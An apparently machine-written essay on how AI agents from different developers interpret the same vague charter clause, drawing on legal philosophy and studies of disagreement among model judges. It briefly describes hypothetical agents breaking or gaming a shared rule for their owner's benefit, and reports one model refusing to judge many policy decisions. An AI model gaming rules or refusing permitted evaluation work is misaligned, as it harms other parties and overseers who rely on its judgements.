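# How different AI agents interpret the same written charter

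## Charters, vague clauses and what counts as a reading

A charter for AI agents is a set of general rules, written in ordinary language, that binds every agent in a group, whoever built it. An agent here is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply) together with its instructions, memory and tools, acting for a person or organisation. Two agents that run on the same model can still behave differently if, for example, one has instructions from a hospital and the other from a freight company. Agents on different models can differ even more. Each agent must work out what the charter's general words mean for the case at hand. Interpretive divergence occurs when two agents reach different verdicts on the same clause and the same facts because they understand the clause differently.

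Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes a constitution for the agents that are starting to manage heating, energy use and renovation decisions in buildings. These agents come from different vendors and act for owners, occupants and operators whose interests partly conflict. The constitution would bind every agent that enters the system, regardless of who built it, and would be harder to amend than an ordinary rule. Ghoroghi distinguishes this from Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. That method shapes a single model, while a building's constitution would have to govern many different models, whatever their inclinations.

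*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) concerns agents that belong to different owners and deal with one another on the open internet, where nobody can control another party's agent by writing its instructions. Humans write the founding rules. The agents then propose and vote on working rules, and a special agent turns the approved rules into smart contracts, which are self-executing programs on a blockchain. Once the rules are code, they no longer depend on ordinary language, but an agent has to interpret that language to write the code.

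Both are designs for institutions. Ghoroghi's paper is a research agenda. Ruan and Zhang's experiment examines whether agents that answer to their owners end up cooperating when 50 to 1,000 of them draw on a common pool. Whether two agents interpret a clause the same way is a separate question. Most of the closest measurements come from tests of single models on company policies, legal texts and model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Any conclusions about a shared charter have to be inferred from these tests. Most of the concepts come from the philosophy of law, which developed around human judges, so they need some adapting to apply to AI agents.

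### An invented clause

No real group has adopted the clause below. It is an invention, and it will serve as the running example:

> No agent may take a disproportionate share of the common compute budget, except in an emergency.

Ten agents share a compute budget of pooled processor time, and one of them books 30% to finish an overdue hospital schedule. Whether this breaks the clause is unclear, because the drafters didn't say what an agent's share should be proportionate to.

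Dividing by head count gives each of the ten agents 10%. The hospital's agent has 30%, which leaves the other nine a little under 8% each. If "emergency" means a sudden danger, a schedule that has been slipping for days does not qualify, so the hospital's agent is in breach.

An agent could instead read the clause as requiring shares in proportion to need. If the hospital's job makes up 30% of all the computing the ten agents have to do, then 30% of the budget is exactly in proportion, so the agent finds no breach and doesn't consider the exception.

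An agent may also accept head count, agree that 30% is too much, and still allow the booking as an emergency, because a hospital without a schedule has wards without nurses and emergencies can develop slowly. Another agent may consider the harm the clause presumably exists to prevent, which is one agent crowding out the rest. If the other nine want only half of the budget between them, a fifth of it is unused even after the hospital's booking, so no one is crowded out. If they want 80%, they are ten percentage points short, and the booking is a breach unless the emergency excuses it.

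All of these readings are defensible, and the need reading and the slow-emergency reading even give the same answer. But if the hospital's deadline were a month later and nothing else changed, the booking would still be allowed under the need reading and no longer allowed under the slow-emergency reading. A single verdict therefore doesn't show which reading an agent holds. A reading is the meaning an agent gives a clause, and it shows in the full set of cases the agent thinks the clause covers. Two agents can appear to agree on a test with one case per clause when they would disagree on the next case.

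### Ambiguity, vagueness and other trouble

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Take", for example, can mean reserve or use up. If the hospital's agent reserves 30% and uses only 9% to finish the job, it has taken three times an equal share in the first sense and less than an equal share in the second. A drafter who notices the ambiguity can easily fix it by choosing another word.

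A term is vague when it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. By head count, a share of 10% is plainly proportionate and a share of 95% plainly isn't, but no one can say at what percentage that changes, and if 14% is acceptable, it seems petty to object to 14.1%. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, or the paradox of the heap. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, the law professor Schauer (2008) recalls Bertrand Russell's answer to a version of it, that some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say where baldness begins.

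Some phrases may have no clear cases. Schauer's examples include "unreasonable" searches, the "best interests" of a child, and a Montana traffic law that set no numerical limit and required only a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, until a court struck it down in 1998. "Disproportionate" comes close to having no clear cases as long as it is unsettled what shares should be proportional to. If the measure is need, for example, an agent with no work to do takes too much even when it takes an equal 10% share.

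People often confuse open texture with vagueness. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term for the possibility that even a precise word will become vague when something unforeseen happens. Schauer illustrates it with a thought experiment by another philosopher, J.L. Austin, about a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Speakers would not know what to call it. In the invented clause, "agent" seems the safest word because a list of ten names settles who is one. But if the hospital's agent starts ten copies of itself and each books 3%, it is unclear whether any agent has taken 30%. The drafters had no view on this, and more careful wording could not have protected them against every such surprise. Schauer complains that a generation of law professors has used "open texture" as a grander word for vagueness. He holds the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart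 partly responsible, because Hart wrote "vagueness or 'open texture'" without making clear whether he meant one thing or two.

A gap is a question that the charter's wording does not address. The clause does not cover who declares an emergency or whether agents may lend their shares, so it does not settle a case in which two other agents willingly hand over their tenths and the hospital's agent reaches 30%. A conflict requires two clauses. If the same charter also required every agent to finish accepted work on time, and shares were divided by head count, the hospital's agent could obey either clause but not both. An agent that ranks punctuality above sharing would approve the booking, and an agent with the opposite ranking would condemn it, even if they agreed on the meaning of every word.

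### Disagreements that are not about meaning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes *Garner v Burr*, an English case from 1951. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres, and Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed their decision, reasoning that the rules aimed among other things to protect road surfaces, and that for this purpose anything on wheels behind a tractor counted as a vehicle. This comes close to a pure difference of reading, because both courts were considering the same coop and everyone involved was competent in English.

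Disagreements between agents will seldom be purely about interpretation. Two agents may agree that an emergency means danger to patients within a day but differ over whether the hospital has a paper rota to fall back on. That is a disagreement about facts, and it disappears once someone stipulates them. Or an agent may read the clause as the others do, conclude that 30% is too much, and book it anyway, because it lost track of the rule halfway through a long task or gave more weight to its instructions. This is a failure to follow the rule, and arguing with the agent about the meaning of "disproportionate" would not fix it. One way to identify such a failure is to ask the agent to judge another agent's booking.

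Agents can also disagree by chance. Developers usually let language models choose their words with some randomness, so one agent may find a breach on seven runs out of ten and no breach on the other three. It may also change its answer when someone makes a trivial change to the wording. This instability can be mistaken for divergence between agents. Two copies of this same agent, judging the booking once each, would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) even though they don't differ in how they read the charter. Anyone who wants to measure divergence between agents has to first measure how often each agent disagrees with itself.

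Bad faith is the hardest to establish. The hospital's agent may favour the slow-emergency reading because it benefits the hospital. An experimenter can test this by swapping the parties, so that the same 30% goes to a rival with an equally urgent job, and seeing whether the verdict changes. A change would show that the agent's reading depends on who gains, but not that the agent is pretending to accept a reading it knows is wrong, which is what people normally mean by bad faith. A model whose instructions mention only the hospital's needs could favour the hospital without any pretence.

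Schauer also gives an example of readers diverging systematically and in good faith. Before baseball's American and National Leagues began playing each other in the regular season, their umpires had different ideas of what counted as a strike, though they used the same written rulebook. Each league's practice was consistent enough that people could tell when an umpire departed from it. Agents from two developers could likewise settle into different but stable readings of the same charter.

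### No vehicles in the park

Discussions of general rules and hard cases usually start from Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, which considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that general words must have some standard instances that no one doubts, or people could not communicate. These instances form a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Deduction cannot settle these cases, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and some idea of what the law ought to be makes one decision better than another. Hart was arguing against the American legal realists, who in his view spent so long on the hard cases that they took them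 for the whole of the law.

Booking 95% of the compute on a busy day is a core case under the compute clause, while the hospital's 30% is in the penumbra if anything is.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart in the same journal. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argues that even core cases depend on the rule's purpose. He asks whether a truck from the Second World War, in perfect working order, would fall in the core or the penumbra of Hart's rule against vehicles in the park if local patriots wanted to mount it on a pedestal there. Fuller thinks an ordinary car is an easy case because anyone can see roughly what the rule is for, whether quiet or safety, and a noisy car threatens both.

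Fuller's other example works better. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man, waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, sits upright and gently snores. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the man with the blanket and frees the passenger has been unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects the answer no.

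If the compute clause is read as limiting each of the ten agents to an equal share, an agent that books 95% when the other nine have no work violates it but inconveniences no one. An agent that books only its tenth, then floods the queue with requests so that the others cannot book, follows the clause's wording but defeats its purpose.

Schauer thinks that Fuller's objection was good but his theory of language was bad. The truck is a problem for the rule only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted a bed of poppies for their memorial, nobody would have thought of the rule. So words have meaning before anyone asks about purpose, and the open question is what to do when the plain meaning gives a bad result.

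Hart did not reply until 1983, in the preface to a collection of his essays. By Schauer's account, he granted that a legal system could draw the line between core and penumbra by purpose or by intent, in which case the truck might well stay, but he still did not accept Fuller's view that every legal system must work that way. This leaves the founders of a charter to decide how theirs should be read. If they don't, an agent that goes by words and an agent that goes by aims will disagree about the truck without either being incompetent.

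Schauer's argument for following a rule's words is that a system may sensibly accept an occasional bad result to keep judges and police officers from modifying rules to serve what they think best, perhaps mistakenly. The argument is stronger when the officials are ten agents from different builders whose judgement nobody has had much chance to examine. Fuller also saw the danger of letting judges modify rules. He imagined a judge reasoning that because a ban on absinthe exists to promote health and absinthe is wholesome, the statute requires everyone to sell and drink it. His safeguard was that a judge may not go beyond what he called the structure of a statute, which includes its relation to other rules. He admitted that he could not state this as clearly as Hart would have liked.

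### Text and purpose

Textualists hold that an interpreter should apply a rule according to the ordinary meaning of its words, while purposivists hold that the interpreter should apply it in the way that serves its purpose. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, describes both camps as trying to be faithful to the legislature but asking different questions to do so. Textualists ask what a reasonable English speaker would convey with the words, and purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve with them.

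Brannon's example is *Arlington v. Murphy*, a 2006 US Supreme Court case. Parents of a disabled child had won a suit against a school district under a statute that let courts award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". They also wanted the fees of an expert who had helped them. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, refused because he found nothing about experts in the statute's wording. Justice Breyer, in dissent, relied on the record of Congress's deliberations and on the statute's aim of guaranteeing disabled children a good public education. He conceded that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but thought it "legislatively the more likely".

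Knowing whether an agent is textualist or purposivist would not be enough to predict its verdict on the hospital. A textualist agent will probably doubt that ordinary speakers call an overdue schedule an emergency, but it still has to choose between head count and need. A purposivist agent may accept the booking because the exception is meant to prevent serious harm, or reject it because the clause is meant to protect the other nine's access.

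Ordinary people consider both a rule's text and its purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who had banned dogs after one ran about and barked. The volunteers knew that the rule was meant to spare customers a nuisance. Nearly all of them (96%) thought that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 90% thought so of a quiet dog that could pass for a toy. The figure was 48% for a guide dog, 44% for a stuffed dog and 27% for a robot dog. Both the extent to which a volunteer considered the thing a dog and the extent to which it bothered other customers predicted the verdict, but the first was the stronger predictor (an odds ratio of 1.57, against 1.30). In later experiments, people who judged spontaneously gave more weight to moral considerations, while people in the more analytic conditions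 kept closer to the text.

These were young volunteers from social media, most without legal training, judging a restaurant's house rule. Their answers are not direct evidence about language models, whose rates of disagreement need to be measured separately. Every volunteer knew the owner's purpose, yet they split evenly on the guide dog. Writing the purpose into a charter clause may narrow the range of readings, but it gives readers no instruction for cases where the purpose and the words conflict.

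### Whether the odd one out is wrong

Suppose nine agents find a breach and one does not. On Hart's view, the dissenting agent is mistaken if the case falls in the rule's core. If the case falls in the penumbra, the agent has made a choice that the rule left open. Others may call that choice unwise or unfair, but not a misreading.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher and prominent critic of Hart, disagreed. His *No Right Answer?* (1978) defends the claim that hard cases have right answers. As Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) explains, he compared judging to writing the next chapter of a novel that other people have begun. The new chapter must fit the earlier ones, so a romance may not become science fiction, and it must also justify them by making the whole book the best it can be. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judges with AI models,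 points out that several solutions may fit the earlier cases equally well. The decider then has to choose by considerations such as justice, policy or principle. Dworkin held that this choice can still be right or wrong, so on his view, if the ten agents split, at least one has erred, even if no one can prove which.

Each view is hard to apply to a charter. Hart gives discretion to a judge, who holds an office and whose decision ends the dispute. Ten agents using discretion are more like ten small legislatures, and their decisions leave the penumbra as unsettled as before. Dworkin's method relies on earlier decisions. A new charter has hardly any, so almost every reading fits, and the choice among them depends almost entirely on justification, where agents with different instructions have most reason to differ.

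The choice between Hart and Dworkin also affects how to read experiments. Researchers who score models against an answer key on hard cases either assume Dworkin's view or treat the key's author as an interpreting authority, someone whose reading others must accept as settled. On Hart's view, it makes more sense to report how evenly the verdicts split in such cases. A low score would then reflect the clause at least as much as the model. Hart's view seems more usable for a young charter. It lets people confidently call the 95% booking wrong, and say the same of an agent that ignores a settled ruling, without having to pretend that the hospital case had an answer all along.

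### Vague on purpose

Drafters often choose vague words deliberately, despite the trouble they cause. Hart, whom Caputo quotes, gave the most basic reason, which is that people who make rules for the future suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". They do not know what cases will arise, and they have not yet decided what they would want in cases they cannot picture. Whoever wrote the compute clause may never have weighed a late hospital schedule against nine other agents' routine work.

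Precision also has drawbacks. Struchiner and colleagues point out that rules usually forbid a type of action in order to prevent some harm, and the type and the harm never match exactly. A ban on drunk driving covers some people who endanger no one and misses some dangerous sober drivers. If the charter said "more than 20%" instead of "a disproportionate share", it would stop the hospital's agent on a night when most of the budget is unused. It would also let five agents book everything between them and leave the other five with nothing. Whoever rewrites the clause has to decide whether an exact rule or an open standard works better overall.

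Brannon lists further reasons why Congress writes vague laws. Legislators use general terms to cover situations they cannot foresee, and they leave wording open as a compromise. The founders of a charter could easily do the same. If half of them want equal shares and half want shares by need, both halves can agree to the word "disproportionate", but they will disagree again over the first large booking.

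Legislators sometimes leave a term vague so that someone else will decide what it means, typically the agency that will enforce the statute. Federal courts can review the agency's interpretation, and their rulings are generally final unless Congress amends the law. If the drafters of a charter write "disproportionate" and appoint no one to interpret it, they also delegate the decision, but to all ten agents at once.

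## How often different models disagree about the same rule

Drafters who leave ten agents to interpret "disproportionate" are relying on them to reach much the same answer. Several groups of researchers have measured how often models do, usually by giving them the same rule and case and comparing their verdicts. The results range from near unanimity to roughly the agreement expected by chance. Much of that variation comes from which cases the researchers chose and what they counted as agreement.

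### Measures of disagreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of judges that give the same verdict. Suppose five models, which form ten pairs, each judge whether the hospital's 30% booking breaks the compute clause. If four find a breach and one doesn't, the six pairs among the four agree, so pairwise agreement is 0.6. If the models split 3–2, three pairs agree on one side and one pair on the other, so it is 0.4.

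Entropy measures how evenly the judges split across verdicts. Each verdict's share of the judges is multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that share, and entropy is the sum of these products with the sign reversed. A 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split has 0.97, close to the 1 bit of an even split between two verdicts.

| Split among five judges | Matching pairs out of ten | Pairwise agreement | Entropy |
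|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.72 bits |
| 3–2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |

A single dissenter among five judges produces three quarters of the entropy of the worst possible split, so the average entropy can look alarmingly high even when most cases have only one dissenter.

Neither measure corrects for chance agreement. Five judges who tossed coins would agree pairwise half the time, be unanimous in one case out of sixteen and average 0.83 bits of entropy. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this with the formula (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where P is the average pairwise agreement across all cases. Pe is the agreement expected if the judges chose verdicts at random, giving each verdict as often as the panel does overall. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

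Kappa only makes sense over a set of cases. Suppose the panel splits 4–1 on each of a hundred cases, half of them towards a breach and half towards no breach. Half of all verdicts are then "breach", so expected chance agreement (Pe) is 0.5 and kappa is 0.2. If the splits are 3–2 instead, still evenly divided between the two verdicts, kappa is −0.2. But if all hundred cases split 4–1 towards a breach, Pe rises to 0.68 and kappa drops to −0.25, although pairwise agreement is still 0.6. Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges, so a figure from a test full of hard cases won't carry over to a charter under which most bookings are plainly fine.

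### Disagreement within one agent

The calculation that gave a 42% disagreement rate between two copies of one wavering agent also works for two different agents. If one finds a breach with probability p and the other with probability q, they disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The first agent disagrees with itself with probability 2p(1 − p), and the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The disagreement rate between the agents exceeds the average of their self-disagreement rates by exactly (p − q)².

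If one agent answers yes to a question about a rule with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, they disagree 82% of the time. Two runs of either agent disagree 18% of the time, so a real difference between the agents accounts for the other 64 percentage points. Agents with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 disagree 52% of the time, but two runs of either agent disagree 48% of the time, so only four points come from a difference between them.

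Agents can disagree because they read a rule differently or because their verdicts vary between runs, and the two causes need different treatment. For example, one agent might reach a given verdict with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. If each ran the case twenty times and reported its most common verdict, both would look steadier, but they would disagree even more often because repeated runs don't remove their difference in reading. A study that runs each model once can't distinguish models that consistently disagree from models whose verdicts vary between runs.

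Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, derive the general version for any number of raters, in which total disagreement over a case is exactly the sum of disagreement within raters and disagreement between them. They also give a simple way to detect an undecided rater: ask both whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Their example is a school policy, "students cannot use AI for their homework", and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material. A rater may answer no to both questions, because the policy neither forbids this nor clearly allows it.

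### Verdicts on single rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, ran the most direct test of how different models judge the same rule. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models. These principles told a model which of two replies to prefer, so the researchers rewrote each one as a requirement for a single reply. For example, an instruction to prefer the reply that did most for freedom, equality and brotherhood became a rule that a reply must support and encourage those things.

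The judges were five open models, whose weights anyone can download: two Qwen models from Alibaba, two Gemma models from Google and Llama 3.3 from Meta. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The cases were 1,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. For each judgment, a model received one rule, one prompt and one reply, and answered yes or no to whether the reply complied with the rule.

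For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that a response "must clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. A rule about desiring only humanity's benefit came next, at 86%. The rules with the least disagreement included one against torture and slavery (24%) and one on freedom of thought and religion (21%).

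The equality rule had an average entropy of 0.81 bits. Five coin flips would average 0.83 bits and would also fail to agree 94% of the time, so the models' verdicts on this rule were about as scattered as chance would make them. This doesn't show that the models were guessing, because He et al. set each model to pick its likeliest next word every time, and a rerun would normally have produced the same answer. Five consistent judges with different ideas of what it takes to "clearly recognize" a right could produce the same numbers. For example, most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with equality, so a judge that requires a reply to mention the right will fail one about spreadsheets, while a judge that only requires it not to be offensive will pass it.

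Some further evidence suggests that this split reflects differences between the models. When He and colleagues told one of the five, Qwen2.5-32B, to interpret the rule in a dozen different ways, its verdicts barely changed, and the entropy across those readings never exceeded 0.03 bits. But the study has no proper measure of instability, because under this setting a model that leans 51 to 49 towards "yes" looks as firm as one that is certain.

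The design also showed each judge one rule at a time, whereas an agent bound by a charter would normally have all of it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this difference on six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, using 500 conversations. The rules were a simplified version of the 57 in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published specification. Each judge assessed each rule on its own and again as part of the full list, five times over. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, seeing the full list changed the rate of violations found by more than chance would explain, and nearly always lowered it.

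In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the reply calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when given all 57. When Liao and colleagues gave the judges just two rules, a judge's verdict on the pair contradicted its separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations. With all 57 rules, the rate rose to between 40% and 80%.

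The figures from He and colleagues may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same five models would disagree if they saw the whole constitution. The figures could be too high or too low, because leniency could reduce disagreement if all the judges stopped finding breaches, or increase it if some became more lenient than others. Liao and colleagues compared each judge with itself, so their results don't show which is more likely. Their results do imply that two agents running on the same model might disagree about a clause just because one loaded the full charter and the other retrieved a single paragraph.

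### Judging against a whole specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used stronger judges and gave them the full Model Spec. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic, o3 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, all 2025 models. Zhang and colleagues generated difficult user requests that forced a choice between two values a model would normally respect. Each judge read a request and a reply from one of OpenAI's models, then called the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Either of the last two counted as flagging the reply.

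Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of replies and with Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 agreed with Gemini on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.42. This is consistent with the other figures, since the pairs agreed 72% of the time on average and would have agreed 52% of the time if each judge had flagged 40% of replies, the overall rate, at random. Three judges choosing between two verdicts either all agree or split 2–1, so these figures also imply that all three agreed on about 58% of replies.

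Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of replies, and Claude's flag rate was 12.6 percentage points higher. Claude alone must have flagged about 22.5% of the replies, and o3 alone about 10%. Claude's greater strictness therefore doesn't explain all of the disagreement. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged, they would have disagreed on only 12.6% of replies.

Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which judge models disagreed about the same reply. In the first, a parent with a high-school diploma asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply provided one with a detailed list of other subjects. o3 found no false statements and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because deliberately leaving out two well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. The judges differed on whether a duty to be factual covers only what a reply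 states or also what it leaves out. In the second case, a request about how banks score loan applications, Claude passed a simplified teaching example, but o3 failed it as financial advice without the required disclaimer. After checking the disagreements, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most came from different interpretations of the principles and few from oversight or error.

The number of breaches a group finds depends heavily on how it combines such verdicts. Among the requests that OpenAI's models had answered most differently, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the replies of all five models broke the specification. This happened in 9.7% of requests by majority vote of the three judges, and in 49.4% if an objection from any one judge was enough. A charter that lets a single agent's complaint establish a breach could therefore produce several times as many breaches as one that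 requires a majority, with the same agents and the same conduct.

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026), who works at a company that builds checks for AI agents, gave four models 231 conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers. The models classified each condition by whether a fixed procedure could settle it or it needed judgement, and did not rule on conduct. GPT-4o classified 41 conditions as suitable for a fixed procedure, and Llama-3.1-70B classified 145 that way, including all but two of GPT-4o's 41. Kappa between the two was only 0.20, but they seem to have ranked the conditions in much the same order and used different cutoffs.

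A vague word in a rule makes it easy for agents to apply different limits. If one agent objects to bookings above 15% and another to bookings above 40%, they will disagree only about bookings between those limits, so anyone who knows both limits can predict the disputes. The crossing pattern between Claude and o3 is harder to manage because neither model is consistently the more cautious one.

Rhodes also tested whether models kept the same labels when a condition was reworded without changing its meaning. Claude Opus changed 33% of its labels on borderline conditions and 5% on control cases, while GPT-4o changed 44% and 7%. On plain cases from two standard test sets, the models agreed with one another almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.99. The share of contested conditions grew with every model added to the panel, so results from three or four judges may understate the disagreement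 among ten agents.

### Agents that have to decide

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents that had to act under a vague policy, whereas in all of the tests above the models judged from the outside. It used Amazon's public returns policy, which accepts most products in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define that phrase. The researchers wrote 40 return requests that depended on such wording and paired each with 10 customer personalities, making 400 scenarios. GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B (all from OpenAI) and Qwen3.6-35B each played the customer-service agent, while a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, played the customer. Each conversation ended in one of seven outcomes, such as a full refund, a refusal, a referral to a human or the customer giving up.

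All four agents reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the scenarios. They reached four different outcomes in 13.3%, and two or three different outcomes in the rest.

To find out how much of the disagreement came from individual models giving inconsistent answers, Borkakoty and colleagues ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios. Two runs of the same model matched 44.7% of the time on average, ranging from 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. The researchers describe these rates as substantially higher than the 4.2%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because 44.7% is the chance that two runs match and 4.2% is the chance that four do.

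Suppose an agent grants a full refund on 62% of runs, a partial refund on 22%, a replacement on 10% and nothing on 6%. Two of its runs match 45% of the time (the sum of the squared shares), which is very close to the study's average of 44.7%. Four of its runs all match only 15% of the time (the sum of the fourth powers). That figure varies with the mixture of outcomes, but it can't be lower than the cube of the pairwise rate, which here is about 9%. Four copies of a single agent with average consistency would therefore all agree in at least 9% of scenarios. The observed rate is 4.2%, so the models do differ, but by much less than comparing 4.2% with 44.7% suggests.

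Borkakoty and colleagues' appendix has the fairer comparison, because both of its figures compare pairs on the same 98 scenarios. Models from different companies matched 26.7% of the time on average, while a model matched itself 44.7% of the time. The disagreement rate was therefore 73% between companies and 55% within a model, so about three quarters of the disagreement would remain without switching models.

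Some pairs agreed less often. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which the same company released four months apart in 2025, matched on 21.1% of scenarios. On average, each disagreed with itself 48% of the time, and they disagreed with each other 79% of the time, so about 31 percentage points come from a real difference between them. Agents that picked outcomes at the study's overall rates, without reading the request, would match about 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 matched Qwen much more often, on 41.7% of scenarios, so models from the same developer don't necessarily interpret a rule the same way.

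Even these figures reflect more than differences in interpretation. The simulated customer varies from run to run and holds some facts back until the agent asks for them, so an agent that asks whether the headphones were used decides on different facts from one that doesn't. The requests were also not a representative sample of returns. From a shortlist of 60, Borkakoty and colleagues kept all 35 on which repeated runs of one model had produced different outcomes, and only 5 on which they hadn't. The 4.2% therefore describes mostly unstable requests, and outcomes would surely vary less on an ordinary day of returns.

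Expert annotators also disagreed about the requests. They went through ten of them, with the policy but without any model's answer, and ticked every outcome an agent might plausibly choose. They ticked identical sets for only one of the ten. On average, the outcomes that both members of a pair ticked made up 46% of those that either ticked. Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity lies in the tasks. That seems right, but the figures can't show whether people or models disagree more, because the annotators could tick several outcomes while each model had to commit to one. On one request, about household goods from separate orders, the models matched 57% of the time and the people 25%. On another, about a discounted bundle of T-shirts, the figures were 10% and 12%.

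A smaller replication used airline customer service, with a policy based on Ryanair's. GPT-4.1 changed its decision across three runs in 16 of 100 scenarios. GPT-5 did so in 46, or in 23 after Borkakoty and colleagues merged outcome labels with nearly the same meaning. The two models chose different resolutions in 47% of scenarios, again more than variation between runs would produce, although overlapping labels may account for part of it.

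### Newer models

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using a different task. Six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1, read a written principle and two chatbot replies and decided which reply the principle favoured. Different models picked the same reply 73.0% of the time, compared with a baseline of 80.5% for a single model's agreement with itself. The disagreement rate within a model (19.5%) was therefore again roughly three quarters of the rate between models (27.0%).

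The 73.0% covers only the comparisons in which both models thought the principle applied, so it leaves out disagreements about whether it applied. Under the compute clause, models could disagree about whether an overdue schedule raises the question of an emergency at all, and that disagreement could easily be more important.

No repeat of Zhang and colleagues' test with the frontier models of late 2026 has turned up. The closest is a check in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon judged whether each of 200 logged decisions violated a policy. Recorded actions and facts determined the right answer, so the policy left little to interpret. The majority verdict matched that answer in 96% of the decisions that had a majority. In a group of 50 where the deciding model had been about equally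 likely to take the action or not, the match rate fell to 85%. These figures don't measure agreement among the three models, because a majority can be right while one model dissents. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused to judge 62 of the 200 decisions, 43 of which were violations. Pairwise agreement doesn't capture such refusals, which are a further complication when agents share a charter.

The result fits the near-perfect agreement that Rhodes found on plain cases with much older models. When applying a rule depends only on facts, models agree, and the newest ones also get the facts right. It would be rash to expect the same progress on words like "disproportionate", because a more capable model should make fewer mistakes about who booked what but can't uncover a limit that the drafters never set.

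### From panels of judges to a shared charter

A search in December 2026 found no experiment that puts agents from several developers under one charter and compares how they read it. Ghoroghi's constitution for buildings is meant for such a mixed group but is only a proposal. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places six agents in a small simulated world under shared written rules and mentions that interpretations differ between runs. However, it measures success by how well the group performs, and a group can score well even if its members understand a rule differently, as long as those differences never lead to conflict.

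The existing figures probably understate disagreement in such a group in some ways and overstate it in others. The judges in He and colleagues' and Zhang and colleagues' tests had identical prompts and no stake in the outcome. The ten agents in the compute example would each have instructions from an owner, which should add disagreement. In DRIP-R, changing only an agent's assigned personality made it noticeably more or less willing to refuse a refund. But agents in a real group could copy one another's verdicts, whereas the judges in these tests worked alone. The tests also concentrate on hard cases, which may seldom arise under a charter.

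Even a reliable pairwise figure wouldn't show how disagreement is spread across cases. Suppose, generously, that Clifford and colleagues' 27% disagreement between models held for ten agents deciding whether bookings break the compute clause. The agents would disagree at about that rate if they typically split between 9–1 and 8–2, or if they were unanimous on half of all bookings and split 5–5 on the other half. In the first group, one or two agents would disagree with the rest on nearly every booking, but a vote would settle the matter. The second group would have no disagreements until a case like the hospital's came up, and then a vote would be tied.

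## What makes one agent read a rule differently from another

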